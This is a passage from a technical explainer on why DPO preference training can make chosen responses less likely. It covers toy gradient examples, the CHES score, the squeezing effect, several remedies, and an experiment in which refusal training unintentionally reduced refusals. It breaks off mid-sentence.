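Suppose a model answers a question with Yes, No or Never, and in the training pair No is the chosen response and Never is the rejected one. The model has a single trainable number, $h$. Each word's score is $h$ times a fixed weight, plus a constant that sets the word's starting probability. The weights are 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes.

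The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to $h$ is the word's weight minus the average weight, with each word counted in proportion to its probability. With probabilities of 0.6 for No, 0.1 for Never and 0.3 for Yes, the average is 0.5, so the gradients are 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5 respectively. The inner product of the gradients for No and Never is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is well above the squared norm of No's gradient, 0.25, so the condition for No's probability to fall is met.

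A DPO step moves $h$ in proportion to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and an SFT step on "No" moves it in proportion to +0.5. Multiplying each movement by a word's gradient gives the change in that word's log-probability.

| Word | Weight | Probability | DPO step | SFT step on No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.1 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| Yes (in no pair) | −1 | 0.3 | +1.5 | −0.75 |

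This model can make Never less likely relative to No only by lowering $h$, which also makes Yes more likely relative to both. If training continues until $h$ has fallen by 3, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.55, and the model answers Yes more than 99% of the time.

A real model also trains the word weights, which pushes No's probability up. In this example, that would add $0.5h^2$ to No's change under DPO, so No would fall only while $h$ is between −1 and 1. If $h$ stayed fixed and only the weights changed, each word would in effect have its own score again. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen word can't lose probability in that case.

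In a large language model, the hidden embedding $h$ is a vector that the network computes from the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has a weight vector of the same size. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Razin and colleagues showed that the more closely another token's vector aligns with this difference, the more probability that token gains.

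Subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common. No and Never both express a negative, so much of the negative meaning cancels out, and what is left may point toward Yes. In every model and token pair that Razin and colleagues tested, the part of the difference perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was larger than the part along it.

### Why chosen-only SFT raises rejected responses too

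In the table above, one SFT step on No raised the log-probability of Never three times as much as that of No. Setting $d_l$ to zero in Chen and colleagues' framework shows that, in general, SFT changes the log-probability of the rejected response in proportion to $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, so it rises whenever the inner product is positive. This is a much weaker condition than the one for the preferred response to become less likely under DPO, which requires the inner product to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$.

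Two answers to the same prompt tend to share a language, a topic and a format, and often whole phrases. When a model learns to begin with "Twelve pens" and end with a price in dollars, it becomes more likely to produce the wrong answer as well as the right one.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In both cases, chosen-only SFT made both the chosen and the rejected responses in held-out preference pairs more likely. The margin between them settled near zero under SFT, while DPO made it much wider. Hong and colleagues reported the same rise under SFT in the 2024 paper that introduced ORPO, a method that combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected response.

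A rise in the probability of both responses isn't a failure in itself. If they rise at the same rate, the model's preference between them doesn't change, and the rejected response may still be far better than most of what an untuned model would write. But SFT doesn't separate the good features of a response from the features it shares with a bad one. In the one-number model, SFT on "No" even shrinks its margin over "Never".

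### Training on a single prompt

To test how simple a training setup can be and still make a chosen response less likely, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement, taken from a set of 1,000 related to the idea that the ends justify the means. They first ran one pass of SFT on the whole set, then 100 steps of DPO on a single randomly selected prompt, with β = 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of answers.

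| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
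| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as "The total is 8 dollars" in the pens example, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as "The total is 6 dollars". In the table, tokens with opposite or unrelated meanings gained probability when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, as the one-number model would suggest. Displacement can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests after training meant to make it refuse more.

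The largest drop in the table was benign because the model still gave the preferred answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but almost all of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front.

The table also makes the falls look more lasting than they were. Each entry gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so the first number is a high point, not the probability before DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the probability of Yes had risen by about 0.53 in the first five steps. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO, so those four don't count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' before-and-after definition.

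The shift toward Yes in OLMo-1B was temporary too. When the model was trained to prefer No to Never, Yes had gained 0.40 by step 5. By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space in front.

The experiments show that training on a single preference pair can make its preferred response less likely even as the loss improves, since the experimenters kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step. The effect also occurs with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

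### Which pairs cause the largest falls

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score that anyone can compute before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

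This score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. If $H_w$ is (2, 1) and $H_l$ is (4, 1), the score is 9 − 5 = 4. If $H_l$ is (1, 2) instead, the score is 4 − 5 = −1.

The score simplifies an exact formula in which each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those two positions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so Razin and colleagues replaced every coefficient with 1. This makes the score fast to compute, because it needs one pass of each pair through the model and no gradients.

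"Unintentional Unalignment" tested whether CHES scores predict this fall in probability by ranking UltraFeedback pairs by score, taking five groups of 512 pairs from lowest to highest, and running DPO separately on each. For every model tested, the ranking of the groups by CHES score exactly matched their ranking by how much the probability of preferred responses fell. Preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the high-scoring groups and gained some in the low-scoring ones. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

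Two simpler measures of similarity didn't predict the drops in the preferred responses' likelihood. One was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to such drops earlier in 2024. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

Some of CHES's success may come from response length. Nearly all the inner products between embeddings were positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This doesn't make the score wrong, because a longer response adds more terms to its gradient, and the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response's gradient is larger. But a high score doesn't always mean that the two responses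 have similar content. Razin and colleagues divided out the lengths when they used the score to filter data.

Yuan and colleagues studied the case where the chosen and rejected responses are identical except for one word in the middle. Under some simplifying assumptions, they showed that a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before that word unchanged, raises the probability of the chosen word, and lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it. The chosen response's overall probability therefore falls more when the shared ending is longer.

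In the pens example, both answers end in "dollars", so DPO pushes that word's score up after "8" and down after "24". The model represents the two contexts similarly, so both pushes act mostly on the same parameters, and the stronger one determines whether the word becomes more or less likely. If "dollars" has a probability of 0.95 in the right answer and 0.9 in the wrong one, the upward push on its score is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.1, so the word becomes less likely in both answers. This result depends on the assumption that shared words are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, which Yuan and colleagues took from Pal and colleagues.

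To test this, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets and varied only the wording of the label. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely. Its likelihood fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", although the extra words carried no information about which label was right.

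The gradients were consistent with this result. The cosine similarity between the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while for the words both answers shared it was much higher and sometimes close to 1. Only one word in each long answer determined whether it was correct, and that word's effect was too small to offset the effect of the others.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response becomes more likely when both responses are single tokens, but their proof holds the hidden embedding fixed. It is therefore consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that a chosen single token can become less likely. When the embedding can change, the outcome depends on which tokens are involved. In GPT-2 small, "Positive" became more likely when the rejected response was "Negative", while in OLMo-1B, "No" became less likely for a time when the rejected response was "Never".

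### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed another mechanism, which they named the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one response, the softmax moves most of the lost probability to whichever response was already most likely, as in the three-response example. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren attributes falls in both the chosen and the rejected log-probability to this effect, along with models' increased tendency to repeat themselves.

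Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation. Ren and Sutherland analyzed a model with a fixed hidden embedding and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen response never becomes less likely in that setting. Squeezing does occur there, but the upward push on the chosen response outweighs it.

The objection is sound for one pair of single tokens, but squeezing could still add to the losses in larger models with many prompts. Squeezing explains where probability goes better than it explains why the chosen response loses it. Its explanation of where probability goes is also incomplete, because in the one-number model DPO moved probability from No to Yes even though No was the most likely word, at 0.6.

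*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy" rejected responses, which are already clearly worse by the model's estimate. DPO reduces a pair's weight as the model learns it, but often not enough to keep the rejected response's gradient from becoming too large and noisy. This fits the gradient condition, in which a larger gradient from the rejected response makes a fall in the preferred response's probability more likely.

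The squeezing effect and coupling drag are separate mechanisms, although Chen and colleagues say that drag explains squeezing. Squeezing happens even if every response has an independent score, because probabilities have to sum to one, whereas drag requires two responses whose gradients overlap.

### Model size and the amount of data

Tajwar and colleagues suspected that preferred responses become less likely because models run out of capacity. They trained with IPO on a toy problem, varying the number of prompts. With few prompts, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With many prompts, both became less likely, and probability shifted to responses outside the data.

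They saw a similar contrast in language models under DPO. The likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fell when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but only the rejected responses became less likely when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, while the chosen ones became more likely. They attributed the difference to the larger model and to the data, since UltraFeedback often pairs answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, making the answers easier to tell apart.

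The comparison changes the model, the dataset and the starting checkpoint at once, so it can't separate their effects. Other results point to the data. When Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral 7B with pairs of Reddit summaries, both responses became less likely, so the drop can happen in a model of that size. The CHES experiment used the same model and number of pairs throughout and drew every pair from UltraFeedback, yet preferred responses became more or less likely depending on which 512 pairs the model was trained on.

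In the single-prompt experiments, the probability of the chosen token fell even when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on just one pair. The drop therefore does not require a large dataset or a shortage of capacity. It also does not require long responses or wording shared between the two responses, since each response was a single token.

Razin and colleagues explained how more data can still make the probability of preferred responses fall further. This can happen when a response is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another, but it can also happen without such a conflict. For example, one pair might prefer "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France, while another, for a different question, prefers "Yes" to "No". Training on the second pair also slightly raises the probability of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" after the first prompt. If "Yes" was already more likely than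 "No" there, the net effect is to lower the probability of "Paris". One pair would have a tiny effect, but a preference dataset may contain many thousands of pairs.

### A starting model that already fits the chosen responses

In a 2024 follow-up paper, Rafailov and others argued that running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO makes it unavoidable that their likelihood falls during DPO, at least if SFT has worked perfectly. Tajwar and colleagues describe this condition as a reference model that exactly matches the distribution of the chosen responses in the dataset.

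The argument is short. If the chosen responses follow the distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

SFT has already maximized the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model doesn't change, so any change to the model lowers that average.

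A fall like this can be desirable. In the earlier example from Won and colleagues' setting, DPO lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses by about 0.06, but it also makes the third response almost twice as likely. That response has the best record in the comparisons, so training on the preference labels should make it more likely.

Tajwar and colleagues doubt that the condition often holds. Developers frequently sample both responses from the reference model, so the chosen ones alone don't follow its distribution. Even after SFT on the chosen responses, a real model may not match them exactly. Razin and colleagues' experiments show that chosen responses can become less likely without an SFT stage. They repeated the single-prompt runs on base models that had skipped it, and the chosen token's probability still fell in every setting. In Llama-3-8B, with Yes preferred over No,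 it fell from 0.94 to 0.10. SFT can still contribute to the fall, because it shrinks the gradients of the chosen responses, which makes the condition for a fall easier to meet.

A weaker version of the argument applies when both responses are fresh samples from the reference model. Pooled together, the chosen and rejected responses then follow the reference model's distribution, so their average log-probability must fall. The average for the chosen responses can still rise, but only if the average for the rejected ones falls by more.

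## When the loss of probability does harm, and what prevents it

Likelihood displacement does harm when the lost probability goes to much worse responses. Safety training runs that risk because the alternative to a refusal is often a harmful answer.

### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 450 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, dropped 15, and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a separate judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

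Both models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the pair consisted of two refusals. For example, when a prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, both of Llama's responses declined and offered other help, in slightly different words. Such a pair provides almost no information about whether to refuse, and it resembles the single-token case in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

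After one pass of DPO with β = 0.1, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Llama now wrote the pyramid-scheme email. The loss decreased as expected, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the run was successful. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because the labels didn't reward helpfulness.

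Razin and colleagues used a fairly high learning rate. They tried five rates and kept the largest at which the loss ended lower than it began. That rate was five times the default in the original DPO experiments, and a lower one might have done less damage.

One result doesn't fit the explanation drawn from the No and Never example. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals, and the refusal rate dropped in both cases. If DPO simply moved probability toward the opposite of what the two responses share, training on two non-refusals should have produced more refusals. Perhaps refusal behavior is easily disrupted, and any large displacement of probability tends to reduce it.

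The experiment did not include chosen-only SFT on these pairs, so it doesn't show how well imitation alone would have worked. There are two reasons to expect imitation to be safer here. First, a refusal was chosen whenever the model produced at least one, so refusals were at least as common among the chosen responses as among the model's own samples. Second, SFT on one refusal tends to raise the probability of similar responses. This is a weakness when the rejected response is bad, but it does no harm when that response is another refusal.

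### Filtering the pairs

Razin and colleagues then compared two remedies. One was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores (their measure of how similarly the model represents two responses). The other was to train on all the pairs but add an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. They also ran DPO on a different dataset, in which every pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal and people provided the labels.

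| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO plus SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose the most of the two remedies |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's weight for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Yet the filtered runs still made the chosen responses much less likely. Llama refused more often despite a fall of 27.7 in log-probability, which makes a response about a trillion times less likely. The pairs that survive filtering mostly contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, so the probability that one refusal loses can go to refusals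 worded differently. This is benign displacement by Razin and colleagues' definitions, so the chosen response's log-probability is a poor guide to whether the training worked.

The filtered dataset has only about 18 pairs (5% of 370 prompts), less than one batch of 32, and no run used 18 random pairs for comparison. Less training might therefore explain part of the difference, but it can't explain the rise in refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. The run on human-labelled pairs is harder to interpret because it used a fifth of the learning rate.

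### Adding supervised loss on the chosen response

Most other remedies change the loss rather than the data. They can be compared by the ratio $d_w/d_l$ from Chen and colleagues, which is the weight on the chosen response divided by the weight on the rejected one. In DPO, this ratio is 1. If the gradients for the two responses have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while a ratio above 2 raises both probabilities.

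The SFT term that Razin and colleagues tested has several inventors. Pang and colleagues used it in 2024 for iterative training on reasoning problems, and others proposed it for general preference data in the same year. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where α sets the strength of the added term. The weight on the chosen response becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-h) + \alpha$, while the weight on the rejected one stays at $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the two weights start at 1.05 and 0.05. The ratio is 21, and it grows during training because $\sigma(-h)$ shrinks and α doesn't. At these settings the method is close to chosen-only SFT with a small push against the rejected response.

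The same α can have a much weaker effect if a developer averages the supervised loss over tokens instead of summing it. For a 200-token response, averaging would cut the added weight from 1 to 0.005 and the starting ratio from 21 to 1.1. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which version of the loss was used.

Cho and colleagues object that an α large enough to protect the chosen response also pulls the model away from the reference model. In their 100-pass run, the SFT term drove the probability of chosen responses toward 100%, and the KL divergence from the reference model grew large. As with plain DPO, a run this long is weak evidence about normal use.

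DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies extra pressure only when it is needed. Write $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each divided by its probability under the reference model. The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta \log t_w - \beta \log t_l)$, and DPO-Positive changes it to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log t_w - \beta \log t_l - \lambda \max(0,\, -\beta \log t_w)\big)$$

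The last term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was at the start. If it becomes less likely than that, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ jumps from 1 to $1 + \lambda$.

In the pens example, DPO gave a loss of 0.47 when the right answer's log probability fell from −12 to −13 and the wrong one's from −10 to −16. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which cancels the whole gap between the implicit rewards and returns the loss to 0.69, so that kind of displacement no longer lowers the loss. The model can still lower it by making the wrong answer even less likely, so the penalty discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability without ruling it out.

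Cho and colleagues emphasize this gap. In a toy network with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response from losing probability but sometimes left it no more likely than before, and some responses outside the data gained probability. DPO-Positive did better in their longer run on a real language model, where it raised the probability of the chosen responses, lowered that of the rejected ones and stayed close to the reference model.

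### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, bounded DPO, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current model and the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log t_w - \beta \log(\lambda t_l + 1 - \lambda)\big)$$

With λ = 0.5, the recommended value, the second logarithm can't go below $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero. After that, only raising the chosen response's probability can reduce the loss. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ starts at 2 and reaches 11 when the rejected response has lost nine-tenths of its probability.

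The expression inside σ starts at zero and never becomes negative if the loss on the pair never rises. So $t_w$ must stay at or above $\lambda t_l + 1 - \lambda$, which is at least $1 - \lambda$. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability, and the log-probability of the right answer about the pens could fall only from −12 to −12.69. The displaced answers at −13 and −16 would have a loss of 0.71, slightly higher than before training.

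The guarantee covers only a dataset with one pair, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. In a dataset with thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and nothing then protects the chosen responses in those pairs.

Each method's training runs started from Qwen2.5 checkpoints already tuned by SFT on the chosen responses. The IFEval scores below are for models trained on UltraFeedback, and the GSM8K scores are for models trained on UltraInteract, a preference dataset for reasoning.

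| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.07 | – | – |
| Chosen-only SFT | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

On IFEval, DPO improved on the small base model by eight points and chosen-only SFT by about six, which suggests that comparing the responses added the other two. Adding more supervised loss to DPO brought less than one further point.

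Bounded DPO scored highest in every column, but the margins are too small to be strong evidence that it is better. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and with 541 prompts the sampling error on IFEval's prompt-level accuracy is roughly two points. Bounded DPO also beat DPO on the same two benchmarks at every value of λ they tried, which is somewhat better evidence than any single score.

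A simpler way to weaken the rejected term is to multiply it by a constant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, put a factor $f$ between 0 and 1 in front of it:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log t_w - f\,\beta \log t_l\big)$$

The ratio $d_w/d_l$ is now $1/f$ throughout training. At $f = 1$ the method is DPO. At $f = 0$ the rejected response drops out of the loss, leaving SFT on only the chosen responses, each with a weight that shrinks as the response becomes more likely.

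Lowering $f$ usually makes the margin smaller. In the notation of the gradient condition, one small step at the start of training changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - f\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. Compared with DPO, the chosen response gains $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and the margin loses $(1-f)\big(\|g_l\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$. Yang and colleagues computed both quantities on UltraFeedback's test pairs for a Llama 3-8B model before preference training. Lowering $f$ would help the chosen response in 71.4% of pairs and slow the growth of the margin in 81.7%.

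They also tried $f = 1.05$, and the model soon produced unreadable text. If both responses lose the same amount of log-probability, DPO's loss stays the same, but the loss falls when $f$ is above 1 and rises when $f$ is below 1. With $f$ above 1, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making everything in the dataset less likely, which is why a change of 5% can matter so much.

### Changing the penalty for drift

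DPO inherits its logarithms from the KL penalty in RLHF. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask what happens with a different penalty. For each response, the KL penalty multiplies the reference probability by $t \log t$, where $t$ is again the current probability divided by the reference one. Replacing $t \log t$ with another function $f(t)$ (unrelated to the constant in DPO-Shift) turns the DPO loss into

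$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

Earlier work had derived this for convex functions. Pipano and colleagues proved that convexity isn't necessary. For smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that slope goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

They then point out that a weaker penalty, applied only to responses in the dataset, would result in the same loss. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, so the weaker penalty is smallest when a labelled response has about 37% of its original probability. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal model puts every labelled response at or below that level. Avoiding this requires a function whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or above, which Pipano and colleagues call displacement-resistant.

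The condition is necessary, but the paper does not show that it is sufficient. It concerns only the optimal solution, whereas the shared parameters cause harm during training.

Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)$$

They describe it as DPO with a β that adapts to each response. When a response becomes less likely than it was at the start, its effective β rises, so any further drop in the chosen response's probability is penalized more heavily.

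Dividing by $t$ also limits the effect of raising the chosen response's probability. Because $(\log t)/t$ is never above 0.37, raising it can widen the gap inside σ by at most 0.004 at β = 0.01, the setting in the paper's experiments. Nearly all of the widening comes from lowering the rejected response's probability. A fall of 4 in that response's log-probability reduces the weight $\sigma(-h)$ from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas DPO at the same β needs the margin to grow by about 220. SquaredPO therefore reaches the point where further changes to the model bring little gain much sooner than DPO does.

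This matters for interpreting the main experiment, in which Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the original model's. The table also includes χPO, an earlier method whose penalty function has its minimum at 0.57.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
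|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO deteriorated badly with longer training, while SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO never scored more than about a point above the 50% expected of a model that had learned nothing, so its stability may come largely from staying close to the starting model. A DPO run with a larger β would help test this, but all three methods used the same β. After one training pass, when DPO is at its best, the two methods performed about the same on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rates of 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO) and on a second chat benchmark.

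SquaredPO did reduce displacement. Chosen responses still lost probability on average, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For a smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

### Setting the two weights during training

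All of these methods choose a rule for $d_w/d_l$ in advance. Chen and colleagues instead measure the gradients as training proceeds and set the ratio to

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

Reward calibration adjusts the weights on the two responses according to the lengths of their gradients. If the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's, the method multiplies the weight on the chosen response by 1.41 and divides the weight on the rejected one by the same number. Substituting these weights into the method's equations shows that the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, and the rejected response's in proportion to $-(1 - \rho)$. A cosine is never above 1, so a small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair can't lower the chosen response's probability or raise the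 rejected one's.

Actual training only approximates this. To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate the two lengths from the last layer and smooth them over many steps, so the ratio is right on average but not for each pair. The extra computation takes only about 24 minutes on an 11-hour run with Mistral-7B.

The largest gain from calibration was on a DPO run that had gone badly wrong. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, but the uncalibrated model had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%. Other preference losses averaged about 36 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration added 0.48 points, and for methods that were already doing well the change was usually close to zero.

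Calibration therefore helps prevent failed runs, but there is little evidence that it improves runs that would have succeeded anyway. The most favourable result on open-ended questions comes from the much weaker Pythia-2.8B, whose calibrated DPO version won 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate per model for all objectives, so tuning it separately for DPO might also have improved some of the bad baselines.

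### Whether likelier chosen responses mean better answers

These methods are all meant to reduce the fall in the chosen response's probability. Yang and colleagues' experiments can be used to check directly whether this helps, because they varied $f$ in small steps while holding the data and the starting model fixed. A lower $f$ gave the chosen responses a higher probability on held-out pairs. The scores below are from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10.

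| Factor on the rejected term | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Among the preference-trained models in the table, those that gave chosen responses the highest probability wrote the worst answers. Raising $f$ from 0.5 to 0.8, which strengthens the push against rejected responses, improved both models even though it made the chosen responses less likely. Since $f = 0$ would be a weighted form of chosen-only SFT, this improvement is also evidence that training against rejected responses helps on this data.

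There is no clear trend between 0.8 and 1. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including schedules that changed $f$ during training. Seven of them beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. The best of 16 runs will often beat a single run by luck, particularly with only 80 questions.

The difference in likelihood was already large at $f = 0.95$. Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO on held-out chosen responses. Lower perplexity means that a model assigns the text higher probability, and here the average token of a chosen response was about four times as likely under DPO-Shift. Yet neither model trained with DPO-Shift at that setting scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench.

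DPO-Shift did better in a second test, where another language model favoured its answers over DPO's when $f$ was close to 1. But the judge's prompt included the dataset's reference answer and instructions to consider how close each answer came to it. This gives an advantage to methods that make chosen responses more likely, whether or not their answers are more useful.

Cho and colleagues' GSM8K scores also support this. Adding the SFT term, the most direct way to keep chosen responses likely, gave a slightly lower score than plain DPO, while DPO-Positive and bounded DPO, which intervene less, did better. Shi and colleagues had already warned in a 2024 study of likelihood over-optimization that making the better response more likely does not necessarily improve performance.

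The Reddit experiment is the best evidence that the loss of probability does harm, since DPO's summaries got worse over the same four passes in which the chosen responses kept losing probability. But it doesn't show that the loss made the summaries worse. Long training at a small β moves the whole model far from its starting point, which could cause both changes.

Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign and needs no remedy in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. An open-ended question has many good answers, so a particular one can lose probability without harm. A model can either refuse an unsafe request or comply with it, and a developer can count how often it does each before and after training.

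## Experiments that remove or reverse one half of the training signal

Yang and colleagues gradually weakened DPO's push against the rejected response. Other researchers have removed one half of the update, or swapped the labels, to see what the model loses. The DPO gradient is the sum of a chosen term and a rejected term, so an experimenter can remove either one while keeping the starting checkpoint, the prompts and the remaining text the same.

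### Tracing what each half contributes

Every DPO step mixes the two halves, so watching probabilities rise and fall doesn't show which half is responsible. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates them with a method called endpoint probing, which works backwards from the finished model:

1. Run DPO to the end and let the final model answer a set of held-out prompts, always picking the most likely next token. These answers are the endpoints.
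2. Go back to a checkpoint saved during the run. Compute $g_{\text{end}}$, the gradient of the endpoints' average log-probability. Moving the parameters along $g_{\text{end}}$ would make the final answers more likely.
3. At the same checkpoint, compute the gradients of the chosen half and the rejected half of the DPO loss separately.
4. Take the inner product of each half's update with $g_{\text{end}}$.

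For one pair, the two scores are

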